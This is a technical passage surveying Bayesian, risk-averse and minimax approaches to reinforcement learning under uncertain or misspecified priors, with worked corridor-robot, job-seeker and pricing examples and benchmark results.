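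Both agents can consider the same environments here. The cautious agent is guaranteed 50 in all of them, but it does as well as possible only when the second arm is no better than the first. The Bayesian agent does well across nearly the whole range, but its guaranteed minimum is slightly lower. Planning with a belief therefore covers more environments if coverage means good performance, but the cautious policy is better if coverage means a guaranteed minimum.

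This trade is favourable only if failed experiments do little harm. If pulling the second arm could break the machine, the agent might lose every later reward by trying it ten times.

### Long imagined futures

Ni and colleagues scaled the idea up in an algorithm called NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian". It has four main steps:

1. Train 100 networks on the record to predict the next state and the reward. The belief gives each network a weight of 1/100.
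2. Draw one network and a piece of recorded history, and let the policy continue from there in an imagined run that uses only this network.
3. End the run when the networks disagree about a step more than they do anywhere in the record.
4. Train a policy with a recurrent memory on recorded and imagined runs, with no penalty for disagreement.

Because the policy sees the history but not which network produced it, this amounts to meta-training on 100 environments.

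Without a penalty, the agent tends to overestimate the value of actions it has never tried. After H imagined steps, it estimates the rest of the return with its own learned value function Q, so its training target is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H · Q.

The errors in Q are usually more serious, because the agent prefers actions whose values it has overestimated. With γ = 0.99, Q has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256, so long runs reduce the overestimation, but they also let the networks' prediction errors accumulate. NEUBAY limits these prediction errors with the stopping rule and with layer normalisation, which rescales values inside each network to stop predicted states from growing explosively.

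Many earlier methods imagined only 1 to 20 steps, but NEUBAY's longest imagined runs reached 256 to 1,000 steps in 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes. Run length mattered more than any other design choice. On the 12 simulated walking and running datasets in the D4RL collection, the average score was 80.1 with the standard stopping threshold, which is the maximum disagreement in the record. The score fell to 45.1 when the threshold was the 99th percentile and to 22.5 when it was the 90th.

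### Results on 33 datasets

The scores below are normalised so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Each comparison is with the best cautious method that also learns a model of the environment.

| Group of tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
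| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

VIPO is the best cautious method in both walking and running groups, and two other cautious methods are best on the robot hand and in the ant maze. NEUBAY scores lower on average than the best cautious method in each of the four groups, but it had the highest mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of these gains were statistically significant.

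The results across datasets fit the bandit fairly well. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets recorded from poor policies, and on 5 of the 7 that combined medium quality with moderately varied actions, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and a narrow range of actions. These 15 datasets contain little information about what happens outside a few familiar actions, so the agent depends heavily on the networks' guesses there.

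Adding a penalty to NEUBAY did not fix this in general. A strong penalty lowered the average score on the 12 D4RL walking and running datasets from 80.1 to 57.4, while a small one hardly changed it. On one hopping dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but the best penalty varied between tasks and nobody could know it in advance. In the ant maze, every penalty made performance worse.

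A separate test removed the policy's memory, so the policy could no longer adapt. The average score fell to 75.8 on the D4RL walking tasks and rose slightly on the NeoRL ones, from 64.7 to 66.8. On the four ant-maze datasets where NEUBAY scored above zero, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3. So in most of the walking tasks, less caution helped more than inferring the context did.

The benchmarks also do little to test drift. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why a trained agent may be uncertain. The recorded data may have gaps, or the environment may have changed since the data were recorded. The 33 datasets test only the first, because the agent is tested in the environment that produced the data. Ni and colleagues argue that offline training should prepare policies for both by preserving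 memory, a tendency to explore and the ability to correct mistakes.

NEUBAY's belief is the weakest part of the method. Its 100 networks, like those in the tokamak experiment, all learn from the same record and can be wrong in the same places. The spread of their predictions for the untried arm of the bandit comes from random starting weights and the network design, so it is not evidence about that arm's reward. Using fewer networks made the results worse (five networks averaged 65.9 on the D4RL walking tasks), but adding more of the same kind cannot supply facts missing from the record. For the comparison, the researchers also tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in the true environment. This is common practice, and the cautious methods had the same advantage, but an agent with only a record cannot do it.

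### Bringing caution back

Many Bayesian methods for offline learning are more pessimistic than NEUBAY. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) observes that they usually build a belief and then reintroduce pessimism when they optimise the policy, which limits how well it can adapt. The recent *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, for example, gives more weight to the networks that predict lower values, so that the expected return under the belief stays below the true return.

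Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect-then-Plan*, instead add a belief to an already cautious policy. While the agent acts, an encoder like VariBAD's updates the belief from the latest observations. The planner takes candidate action sequences from the cautious policy, predicts their returns with the learned models and averages those returns over the belief. They report that this improved several cautious policies and made them more resilient to changed dynamics.

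An agent that plans with a belief still has good reasons to keep some caution. Rigter repeats the argument that passengers will not be very reassured if a self-driving car only typically avoids crashes. Sharma and colleagues add that a new patient has one true set of physiological parameters, so any prior that spreads its probability over several sets is wrong about this patient. The next three methods keep the belief but protect the agent against errors in the belief's weights.

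### An adversary who shifts the prior

Sharma and colleagues let an adversary change the prior within limits before the agent acts. With a finite list of contexts and prior probabilities b(c), the agent solves

max over π of [ min over ζ of Σ b(c) · ζ(c) · V(π, c) ].

The adversary multiplies the probability b(c) of each context by a factor ζ(c), and the new probabilities must add up to one. In the tested version, no factor may exceed 1/α, where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. This objective equals the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share α of contexts. With α = 1, the adversary can't change the probabilities and the agent is Bayes-optimal. As α approaches 0, the agent plans for the worst context on the list.

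In the corridor with a 5 percent prior for ice, α = 0.2 lets the adversary raise the probability of ice to 25 percent. The robot then leaves after four net failures instead of five. It avoids the corridor from the start only if α is below about 0.051, which lets the adversary make ice almost certain.

The algorithm, RAMCP, finds the solution by fictitious play, in which two players repeatedly respond to each other's average strategy so far. The agent updates a search tree like BAMCP's, and the adversary solves a small linear program to find the most damaging weights. RAMCP weights the simulations in a single tree, which avoids building a new tree for every set of weights. Sharma and colleagues prove that one version converges to the optimal policy. A faster version has no such proof but behaved almost identically in their bandit experiment.

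They also simulated a patient whose health ranges from 0 (death) to 19 and starts at 3. There are three treatments and 15 possible response profiles. The prior gives one profile probability 0.25 and each of the others 0.0536. The Bayes-optimal policy did best when the prior was right, but its results dropped quickly as the true probabilities moved away from the prior. With α = 0.2 the results were steadier but lower. With α = 0.6 the policy lost little under the correct prior and was still more robust than the Bayes-optimal policy.

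### Protection against bad luck as well

RAMCP takes the expected return within each context, so it ignores how much returns vary by chance once the context is fixed. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies CVaR to the total return of a run, which varies with both the context and chance. A taxi can be late because of heavy traffic that day, which the agent can learn, or because of several red lights in a row, which it can't.

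They prove that this objective is also a game against an adversary. The adversary may reweight the prior and the transition probabilities within each context, as long as the probability of any complete history grows by a factor of at most 1/α. Their algorithm, RA-BAMCP, searches a tree in which the agent, the adversary and chance take turns, and each node records how much of the adversary's 1/α budget remains. Because the adversary has a continuum of possible moves, the algorithm uses a statistical model of the moves tried so far to choose which ones to try next. It also has to update the belief at every node, which rules out complex priors.

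In a betting game with unknown odds, the agent starts with 10 units and can bet in six rounds. Under the prior, the average chance of winning is 10 in 11. Ordinary BAMCP ended with 59.36 units on average but had nothing left in the worst 3 percent of runs. With α = 0.03, RA-BAMCP ended with 10.00 on average, so it hardly bet. With α = 0.2, it averaged 46.84 overall and 20.09 in its worst fifth of runs, compared with 17.07 in the worst fifth for BAMCP.

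In a car-navigation task with unknown travel times, BAMCP earned 50.16 on average and 5.56 in the worst 3 percent of runs. RA-BAMCP with α = 0.03 earned 29.56 and 23.51, and took about three times as long to compute. All 2,000 test runs in each task drew their environment from the agent's own prior, so these results show protection against unlucky draws but don't test protection against a wrong prior.

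### The worst possible prior

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, remove the designer's prior altogether. Nature chooses the prior that is worst for the agent, and the agent chooses its policy at the same time. If the agent tried to maximise return, nature could simply choose environments without rewards. The agent therefore minimises regret, the return it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment:

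min over π of [ max over b of Σ b(c) · (V\*(c) − V(π, c)) ],

where V\*(c) is the best possible return in context c.

For a finite list of environments, it provably makes no difference whether the policy or the prior is chosen first, as long as the agent may randomise. For any fixed policy, the regret is linear in the prior, so some prior that puts all its weight on a single environment always maximises it. Choosing the worst prior therefore leads back to a worst-case objective over the same environments, with regret in place of return.

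The corridor example shows how much the two differ. With γ = 0.95, the worst prior gives ice a probability of about 0.75. The best policy against that prior leaves after two net failures with probability 0.58 and after three with probability 0.42. On either floor, it earns 0.36 less than an agent that knows the floor. By the same measure, a robot that always takes the detour loses nothing on ice but 10 on a dry floor, and a robot with a fifty-fifty prior loses up to 0.44.

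| Robot | Net failures before leaving | Return on a dry floor | Return on ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 2 or 3, at random | 15.64 | 5.64 |
| Adversary with α = 0.2 | 4 | 15.97 | 5.44 |
| Bayes-optimal, 5 percent ice | 5 | 15.99 | 5.33 |
| Knows the floor | – | 16.00 | 6.00 |

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a cutting-plane method to find the worst prior for a finite list. Each step picks a prior near the middle of the remaining candidates, computes the Bayes-optimal policy for it, and uses that policy's regret to discard a side of the candidate set that can't contain the worst prior. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume. For infinite sets, they alternate between slightly improving the policy and slightly worsening the prior, which isn't guaranteed to work in general.

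With 16 random environments, the resulting policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the Bayes-optimal policy for a uniform prior. In another test, on environments with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, the approach produced the most robust of three policies, using six priors. For two-armed bandits, the worst priors made the arms look alike in advance, so the agent had to learn everything by trying them.

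### Does reweighting ever add an environment?

Sharma and colleagues' adversary multiplies the prior probabilities, so a context with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever α is. Nature in the minimax-Bayes game can choose any prior, but only over the set of environments the designer supplied. The policy gets a stronger guarantee over that same set, because its regret is bounded in each environment and not just on average.

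RA-BAMCP is a partial exception, since its adversary also changes the transition probabilities inside each context. Suppose α = 0.2 and the adversary leaves the prior unchanged but makes crossings of the dry corridor fail more often. Over ten crossings, it can make ten failures in a row at most five times as likely, so the failure probability can rise from 0.2 to 0.2 × 5^(1/10), or 0.235. The robot then plans for a floor to which its prior gave zero probability.

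The range of added floors is narrow and shrinks as the task gets longer. Over 100 crossings, the failure probability can rise only to 0.203. Over ten crossings, the adversary can raise it to 0.24 if it first moves as much weight as it can to the icy floor. The leaking corridor, which fails half of the time, is still not covered. A transition that is impossible in every context of the prior also stays impossible, because zero times any factor is zero.

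## What happens when the true environment is outside the prior?

Reweighting a prior helps only if the true environment is already in its support. An agent whose prior leaves out the true environment usually becomes more confident in a false one as evidence accumulates.

### Wrong weights on the right list

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, worked out how much wrong weights can cost an agent that uses Thompson sampling. They measure the error by the total-variation distance ε between the true prior and the agent's prior, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any one set of contexts. For example, if 10 percent of corridors are icy and the robot's prior for ice is 5 percent, ε is 0.05. Over a task of H steps, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns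 at most

2 · H² · ε · B

less than Thompson sampling with the right one. B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions in the same context.

One factor of H in H² comes from the probability that the two agents' runs diverge, and the other comes from the loss when they do. At each step, the agents' beliefs differ by at most 2ε on average over the histories that occur. Each agent acts on one draw from its belief, so the probability that they choose differently is also at most 2ε. Over H steps, the probability that their runs diverge is therefore at most 2Hε. A run that diverges can lose at most B on each of its H steps, or BH in total.

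No agent can lose more than H · B in H steps, so the bound is useful only while 2Hε is below 1. With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the bound reaches 50 at 50 steps, which is the most any agent could lose, so it guarantees nothing from then on. For the robot with ε = 0.05, this happens after 10 crossings. The bound cannot be improved much in general, because Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss reaches about H²ε/2, a quarter of the bound. These cases need a tiny ε and far more actions than steps.

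The bound applies to algorithms whose choices change gradually with the belief. An exact Bayes-optimal planner can switch actions abruptly, but it has a better guarantee. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, moving a share ε of the probability from some contexts to others changes any policy's average return by at most εH. The planner picks the policy with the highest average return under the wrong prior, so it can overrate that policy by up to εH and underrate the best policy under the true prior by up to εH. It therefore loses at most 2εH, which is 2 percent of the largest possible return when ε = 0.01, however long the task.

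Both guarantees average over contexts drawn from the true prior. If the agent faces a single fixed environment and its prior assigns that environment probability p, then ε is 1 − p. The shop that put 90 percent on a price war when times were normal had ε = 0.9, and neither bound limits its loss. If the prior assigns the true environment zero probability, ε is 1 and both bounds exceed the largest possible loss at every horizon.

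An agent that faces many related tasks can reduce ε by estimating the prior from earlier ones. For bandits with rewards of 0 or 1 and independent arms, Simchowitz and colleagues show that the number of earlier tasks needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many tasks. They also simulated a bandit with six arms, in two groups of three with correlated rewards, and only 10 steps per task. An agent that spent 5,000 tasks learning both the average rewards and the correlations earned close to the reward of an agent with the correct prior. An agent that learned only the averages levelled off at a much lower reward.

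### What a grain of truth buys

In very long tasks, the size of the error in the prior's weights matters less than whether the prior gives the true environment any probability at all. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, and machine-learning researchers call it realizability. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) tested the same algorithm with four families of prior and illustrates how the effect of wrong weights fades. Heavy-tailed and lopsided priors made the early results more variable, but long-run regret grew at the same rate under all four.

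If a learner's prior gives the true environment positive probability, then with probability one its forecasts of the entire future converge to the true probabilities. Blackwell and Dubins proved this in 1962, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates it. The theorem covers forecasts about infinitely many events, such as the claim that all ravens are black.

Correct predictions do not guarantee good actions, because the agent learns only about the consequences of what it does. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that a Bayes-optimal agent may never learn to act optimally, even if its prior gives the true environment positive probability (a "grain of truth"). This happens when one wrong action can cause a permanent loss. If the prior makes a safe action look dangerous, the agent avoids it and never finds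 out that it was safe. Thompson sampling tries such actions often enough to learn, but sometimes the action really is dangerous and the agent suffers the loss.

Adding contexts can even break the condition when the environment contains other learning agents. Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player's prior covers only policies that cooperate until step t, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to such a prior is also one of these policies, so each player's prior includes the other's policy. If both players add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response falls outside the enlarged prior. Leike and colleagues construct a class that avoids this problem and contains every computable policy, but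 it relies on idealised machines that real ones can only approximate. Some theories drop the condition altogether.

With infinitely many contexts, an agent can fail to learn the true environment even when it is in the support of the prior. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) recounts a 1986 result by Diaconis and Freedman, in which learning fails although the prior puts some probability near every possible environment, in the ordinary sense of "near". Reliable learning requires the prior to give positive probability to environments whose predictions are arbitrarily close to the truth.

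In a short task, though, giving the right context a tiny prior probability doesn't help if the task ends before the evidence can raise that probability. Simchowitz and colleagues use the example of a news site that has only a few chances to recommend an article before a new visitor leaves.

### Beliefs settle on the closest wrong environment

If the prior gives the true environment zero probability, the belief still tends to concentrate, but on the wrong contexts. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that it ends up confined to the contexts closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this result to much richer families of contexts.

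For a corridor with true success rate t and a context with success rate q, the divergence is

t · ln(t/q) + (1 − t) · ln((1 − t)/(1 − q)).

It measures how much log-probability the context loses per attempt, on average, compared with the true rate. Suppose a leak leaves the corridor passable 45 percent of the time:

| Context | Success rate | Divergence from the true corridor | Better route in this context |
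|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 0.297 | corridor |
| Icy | 0.2 | 0.159 | detour |
| Half passable | 0.5 | 0.005 | corridor |

The robot's prior includes only dry and icy floors, and ice is the closer of the two to the true environment. In ten attempts, the robot averages 5.5 failures and 4.5 successes, a net of one failure, which multiplies the odds of ice by 4. If the robot kept trying the corridor, it would become certain that the floor was icy.

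The Bayes-optimal robot with γ = 0.95 leaves the corridor when failures outnumber successes by five. On a floor where failures are more common than successes, this is bound to happen, and it takes 50 attempts on average. From then on, the robot earns 0.3 per crossing, although the corridor would give it 0.45. A different prior only changes the delay. Even a robot that starts with a one-in-a-million prior for ice leaves after 130 attempts on average.

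The same thing happens at every success rate from just above 0.3 up to 0.5, where the corridor is the better route but the robot is certain to abandon it. At 0.55, dry becomes the closest context. If the robot becomes sure the floor is dry, it overestimates the corridor's success rate as 0.8 but still takes the right route. It has a 37 percent chance of leaving the corridor through bad luck. A wrong belief does harm when the closest context calls for a different action than the true environment does.

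Adding a third context with success rate 0.5 fixes most of the problem, even though the true rate, 0.45, is still not in the prior. The half-passable floor is now by far the closest context to the truth, and a robot that becomes sure of it stays in the corridor. But the robot can still leave before it has enough evidence. Suppose its prior is 90 percent dry, 5 percent half passable and 5 percent icy, and it compares only the next rewards. It leaves if its first four attempts fail, which happens 9 percent of the time. Including later runs of failures, the chance that it leaves for good is a little under 40 percent. A planner that counted the value of information would keep trying for longer and leave less often.

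Beliefs need not settle if two contexts are equally close to the true environment. In an example that goes back to Berk, someone tosses a fair coin but believes it lands heads either 25 or 75 percent of the time. Esponda and Pouzo explain that the log-odds then follow a random walk with no drift, so the belief swings forever between near certainty in one value and near certainty in the other. When explanations tie, a tiny error in the model can also change which one the belief settles on. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives an example in which an arbitrarily small error does this without changing the set of best-fitting explanations.

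Even if every context in the prior is false, the extra prediction loss relative to a context with prior probability p is still at most log(1/p). But according to *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, beliefs can still oscillate, probabilities can be miscalibrated, and estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes can be badly off. An agent that plans with its belief relies on these estimates.

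### When the policy determines which environment is closest

The robot judged ice to be closest because it had tried the corridor. If it had taken only the detour, both floors would have fitted its data perfectly. Which context is closest therefore depends on the data, and the agent's policy determines the data. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, define a steady state that takes this loop into account. It consists of a policy and the long-run share of time m(s, a) that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The pair is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief over contexts meets three conditions:

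- the policy is optimal for an agent that holds this belief fixed;
- the belief gives probability only to contexts that minimise Σ m(s, a) · D(s, a), where D(s, a) is the divergence between the true next-state probabilities and the context's;
- m is the share of time that the policy really produces in the true environment.

In the corridor with a true success rate of 0.45 and two contexts, the only equilibrium is always taking the detour. Both contexts fit the detour's data equally well, so the agent can believe in ice, and that belief justifies the detour. Always taking the corridor is not an equilibrium, because its data make ice the closest context, and the detour is better on ice. Any mixture of the two routes fails for the same reason.

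With the half-passable floor on the list, there are two equilibria. In one, the agent takes the corridor and believes the floor is half-passable. In the other, it takes the detour and believes the floor is ice. Esponda and Pouzo propose a refinement that keeps only equilibria that survive when the agent has to try every action now and then. Occasional attempts at the corridor show that the half-passable floor fits best, so the detour equilibrium disappears. With only two contexts on the list, the same attempts support the belief in ice and the detour equilibrium stays, because forced exploration can't add a missing context to the list.

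### A job seeker and a monopolist

Esponda and Pouzo's job seeker knows how wages vary but not how often offers arrive, and she assumes the chance of an offer is the same in every period. In fact, offers are scarcer in periods when employers fire more people. Suppose, for illustration, that good and bad periods are equally common. In good periods, 5 percent of workers lose their jobs and 80 percent of the unemployed get an offer. In bad periods, the figures are 15 and 40 percent.

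The worker learns about offers only while she is unemployed. If she has just turned down a job, her chance of an offer is the plain average, 0.6. If she has just lost one, it is 0.5, because three in four firings happen in bad periods. The single number that best fits her experience lies between 0.5 and 0.6, so she is too pessimistic about finding work and accepts wages she should turn down. Because she accepts more jobs, more of her unemployment follows a firing, which pulls her estimate further towards 0.5.

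Her model also distorts the decision by making her underestimate how much turning down a job improves her chance of a new offer next period. That chance actually rises from 0.05 (the chance of losing the job and finding another at once) to 0.6, a gain of 0.55. She calculates a gain of between 0.45 and 0.54, depending on her estimate.

The monopolist sells at most one unit per period at a low or a high price. A sale in one period makes a sale in the next more likely, but she believes demand does not depend on the past. Suppose that at a price of 10 she sells with probability 0.4 after a period without a sale and 0.8 after a sale, and that at a price of 20 the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6. The best plan is to charge 10 after no sale and 20 after a sale, which earns 8 per period on average.

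If she always charges 10, she sells in two periods out of three and earns 6.67 per period. When she occasionally tries 20, she sells 43 percent of the time, so the higher price appears to earn 8.67 and she raises her price. If she always charges 20, recent sales become rare, demand weakens and she earns only 4. When she then occasionally tries 10, it appears to earn 4.80, so she lowers her price. In the steady state she charges 20 in three periods out of four and both prices seem to earn 5.33, so she has no reason to change, even though she would earn more by always charging 10.

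The error can also make her prices too low. Suppose the higher price is 15, with the same sale probabilities, and she cares only about the current period. She then always charges 10, although after a sale she would earn 9 on average by charging 15 and only 8 by charging 10.

Her estimated sale rate for each price is correct on average, given how she behaves. Her model fails because it omits the effect of the last sale. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) turns the equilibrium conditions into linked optimisation problems that a computer can solve. In principle, a designer who suspects a particular omission could use this method to calculate the behaviour an agent would settle into.

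### Why experimenting can have negative value

In the equilibrium, the agent plans with a fixed belief, which can lead to mistakes even when the prior contains the truth. Esponda and Pouzo give an example with an unknown number θ that is either 0 or 1. A safe investment pays 2/3. The agent can instead pay 1/3 for an option. If θ is 1, the option leads to state A, where a risky investment pays 3(1 − θ). If θ is 0, it leads to state B, where a risky investment pays 3θ. Both states also offer the safe investment.

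The risky investment therefore always pays nothing. But an agent with a fixed fifty-fifty belief expects it to pay 1.5 in either state. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agent values the option at −0.33 + 0.95 × 1.5, or 1.09, and prefers it to the safe investment. An agent that updates its belief knows that arriving in state A will reveal that θ is 1. It plans to invest safely there, values the option at 0.30 and declines it.

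Esponda and Pouzo define the value of experimentation as the expected value of the next state with belief updating minus its expected value without updating. Here it is 0.67 − 1.5 = −0.83. It could never be negative in the corridor, because a crossing changed only the belief. Here, the new state itself carries information about θ, and a planner with a fixed belief ignores that information and expects a reward that can't occur. Information does not harm an agent that plans for it, so the negative value reflects how much planning in the mean MDP can overrate an action.

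A patient agent that keeps choosing the safe investment is in a steady state that is not an equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo prove that steady states of sufficiently impatient agents are always equilibria. For patient agents, their result also requires that the agent expects to learn nothing more from any action.

### Thompson sampling with two wrong models

These results describe the behaviour an agent settles into, if it settles. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies what Thompson sampling does in the long run with two actions and two models, both of which may be wrong. Suppose model A predicts an average profit of 1 from a high price and 0 from a low price, model B predicts the reverse, and profits vary around their true averages with normally distributed noise. On average, each observation favours the model whose prediction for that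 price is nearer to the true average.

| True average profit, high and low price | Model favoured by charging the high price | Model favoured by charging the low price | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | A | B | settles on one price, possibly the worse one |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | A | A | settles on the high price |
| 0.4 and 0.2 | B | A | switches between prices for ever |

In the top row, believing either model leads the firm to charge the price whose data support that model, so early luck determines which model the firm comes to believe. In the bottom row, each model leads to the price whose data count against it, so the firm's belief never settles. The firm ends up charging the high price about three quarters of the time, because only that proportion balances the evidence for the two models. An outsider would see prices vary although the market had not changed. In both rows,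 the firm can keep losing money at a constant rate, and Thompson sampling's exploration does not prevent this.

Dai and colleagues prove sufficient conditions for the belief to keep moving among all the models when there are more than two. These conditions become harder to meet as the number of models grows, so the researchers expect the belief to usually settle on one model or a few.

### When could the agent notice?

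Esponda and Pouzo observe that agents in this literature never consider that their model might be wrong. A practical agent could check for this by comparing its predictions with what happens. In the corridor with a success rate of 0.45, a robot that leaves after 49 attempts has seen 27 failures and 22 successes. On ice, it would expect about 10 successes, and the chance of 22 or more is about 1 in 14,000. On a dry floor, it would expect about 39, and the chance of 22 or fewer is even smaller, so neither floor on its list is plausible.

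But its belief does not reflect this. Five more failures than successes give a 98 percent probability of ice, whether the robot has made five attempts or 49. The robot needs only this difference to choose between its two contexts, but it also needs the total number of attempts to check whether either context fits. An agent that stores only its belief does not keep that total.

The robot may also leave too soon to detect the misfit. Half the time, it leaves within 25 attempts. If it leaves on the 25th, it has seen 10 successes, which would happen on ice about 1.7 percent of the time, so the evidence of a misfit is only moderate. If it leaves after failing its first five attempts, its observations are consistent with ice.

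*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a running test that suits this situation, although it applies the test to players who depart from an agreed strategy. After each observation, the agent divides the observation's probability under an alternative model by its probability under the current model, then multiplies a running product by the result. To test its current model, ice, against an alternative success rate of 0.5, the robot multiplies the product by 2.5 after each success and by 0.625 after each failure. If the floor really is icy, the product has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, so the robot can check it after every attempt. If the true success rate is 0.45, the product takes about 45 attempts to reach 1,000.

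The test needs an alternative, or an average over several plausible ones. The running product is also the factor by which Bayes' rule would multiply the odds of a half-passable floor against ice, so the test amounts to adding a context to the prior, except that the robot doesn't have to include the extra context in its planning until the alarm sounds.

Another approach detects misfit without specifying an alternative model. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) compares the ordinary belief with a second distribution over the same parameters, chosen to predict well. As data accumulate, the ordinary belief narrows to a single "least bad" parameter. The second distribution stays spread out if no single parameter fits, so a large gap between the two signals misfit. In the corridor, a mixture of 42 percent dry and 58 percent icy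 predicts a success rate of exactly 0.45 and would keep the robot on the better route. The ordinary belief moves away from this mixture because Bayes' rule assumes that one of the two floors is the true one throughout. The paper reports that detection becomes harder when the model has many parameters to fit.

Errors in flexible models are harder to detect because the models' estimates adjust to compensate for them. The job seeker's estimate of the chance of an offer matches the average of what she has seen, so checking that average does not reveal the error. She would have to compare offers after firings with offers after refusals, a distinction that her model treats as irrelevant. The monopolist would likewise have to compare sales following a sale with sales following no sale.

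A wrong prior can also steer the agent away from the observations that would show it is wrong. Sloman, Bharti and Kaski (2023), in *Bayesian Active Meta-Learning Under Prior Misspecification*, study a learner that chooses what to observe to separate knowledge that transfers between tasks from facts about the present one. A wrong prior biases these choices. They propose a diagnostic for this risk, and when it indicates a risk of bias, the learner concentrates on identifying the present task.

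Passing such checks can't show that a model is adequate. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2024) shows for a class of economic models that data can set a lower limit on how wrong a model is, but generally not an upper limit. It also finds that basing decisions on the best-fitting parameter is justified only in special cases, roughly when the error is negligible.

While the robot takes the detour, it learns nothing about the corridor, so it can check for a misfit only by trying the corridor again. If it did so once every 20 crossings, it would lose an average of 0.005 per crossing if the floor really was icy. At a success rate of 0.45, the running test needs 45 attempts, which would take about 900 crossings.

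## How do trained agents fare in environments they were not trained on?

If an exact Bayesian agent's prior leaves out the true environment, its belief usually moves towards the closest context in the prior, and the agent acts on that belief. A meta-trained network may not do even this, because training shapes its responses only to the kinds of history that occur during training. The network still produces an action for any other history, but only a test can show whether that action makes sense. Researchers often call all such tests "out-of-distribution", although some are much harder than others.

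### Three kinds of unfamiliar environment

Suppose a designer trains the robot on corridors with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8. The detour still pays 0.3, and the robot crosses once a day. It could then meet three kinds of unfamiliar corridor:

- New draw: the success rate is 0.45, which may never have come up in training but lies within the trained range.
- Value beyond the trained range: the success rate is 0.1 or 0.9.
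- New kind of change: the corridor is open on odd days and closed on even days, a pattern that no single success rate describes.

An exact planner with a uniform prior over the trained range usually ends up on the better route in the first two cases. Its belief concentrates near 0.8 if the true rate is 0.9, and near 0.2 if the true rate is 0.1. In the odd-and-even corridor, its belief settles near 0.5, so it uses the corridor every day and averages 0.5 per crossing. A robot that noticed the pattern would take the detour on even days and average 0.65.

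### Training on the hardest tasks

Most meta-training studies test agents on new draws from the training distribution, where a good average can hide poor performance on some tasks. Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, examined PEARL, the posterior-sampling method, on a simulated four-legged "ant" that must run at a target velocity. In training, both components of the velocity were drawn uniformly between −3 and 3. The gap between the best possible return and PEARL's return was larger for fast targets, although these were within the training range. PEARL's average would therefore drop if fast targets became more common, even if every target stayed within that range.

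Their own method, AdMRL, searches for the worst task instead of drawing tasks at random. It looks for the model of the dynamics that solves

min over models of [ max over tasks of (best return − return of the policy planned in the model) ].

The training loop has four steps:

1. Plan a policy for the current task inside the learned model.
2. Run the policy in the real environment, and use the data to improve the model and the policy until the policy is nearly optimal.
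3. Compare the first policy with the improved one, and calculate which change to the task would widen the gap between them.
4. Change the task in that direction and start again.

AdMRL earned higher average returns than PEARL and MAML with fewer training tasks and samples. It used 10 or 20 tasks and 0.4 or 0.8 million samples. PEARL used 150 tasks and 2.5 million samples. MAML, which learns starting weights that a few updates can adapt to a new task, used 150 tasks and 80 million samples.

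Lin and colleagues also trained agents on the same square of velocities and tested them on targets outside it, up to 5 in each direction. AdMRL had a much smaller gap than two versions of the method that drew training tasks at random, and its model predicted the ant's movements more accurately. In a related task, the search quickly moved to the edges of the range, where the ant produces data about extreme movements that random tasks rarely require.

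This success is little evidence that an agent can infer a hidden context, because AdMRL had nothing to infer. The dynamics were the same in every task, and AdMRL was given the reward function of each test task. Lin and colleagues consider it hard, perhaps impossible, to prepare for a shift without knowing the family of test tasks.

### A population of policies

Designers who expect the task distribution to shift usually don't know how large the shift will be, so Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, trained several policies, each for a different shift size ε. Each policy minimises its average regret under the worst distribution of tasks within a distance ε of the training distribution. With ε = 0 this is ordinary meta-training. A policy trained with a large ε can handle more tasks but adapts to each one more slowly.

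At test time, the agent treats the policies as the arms of a bandit and chooses among them by Thompson sampling. Each pull is a full trial on a new task, and the agent has 250 pulls.

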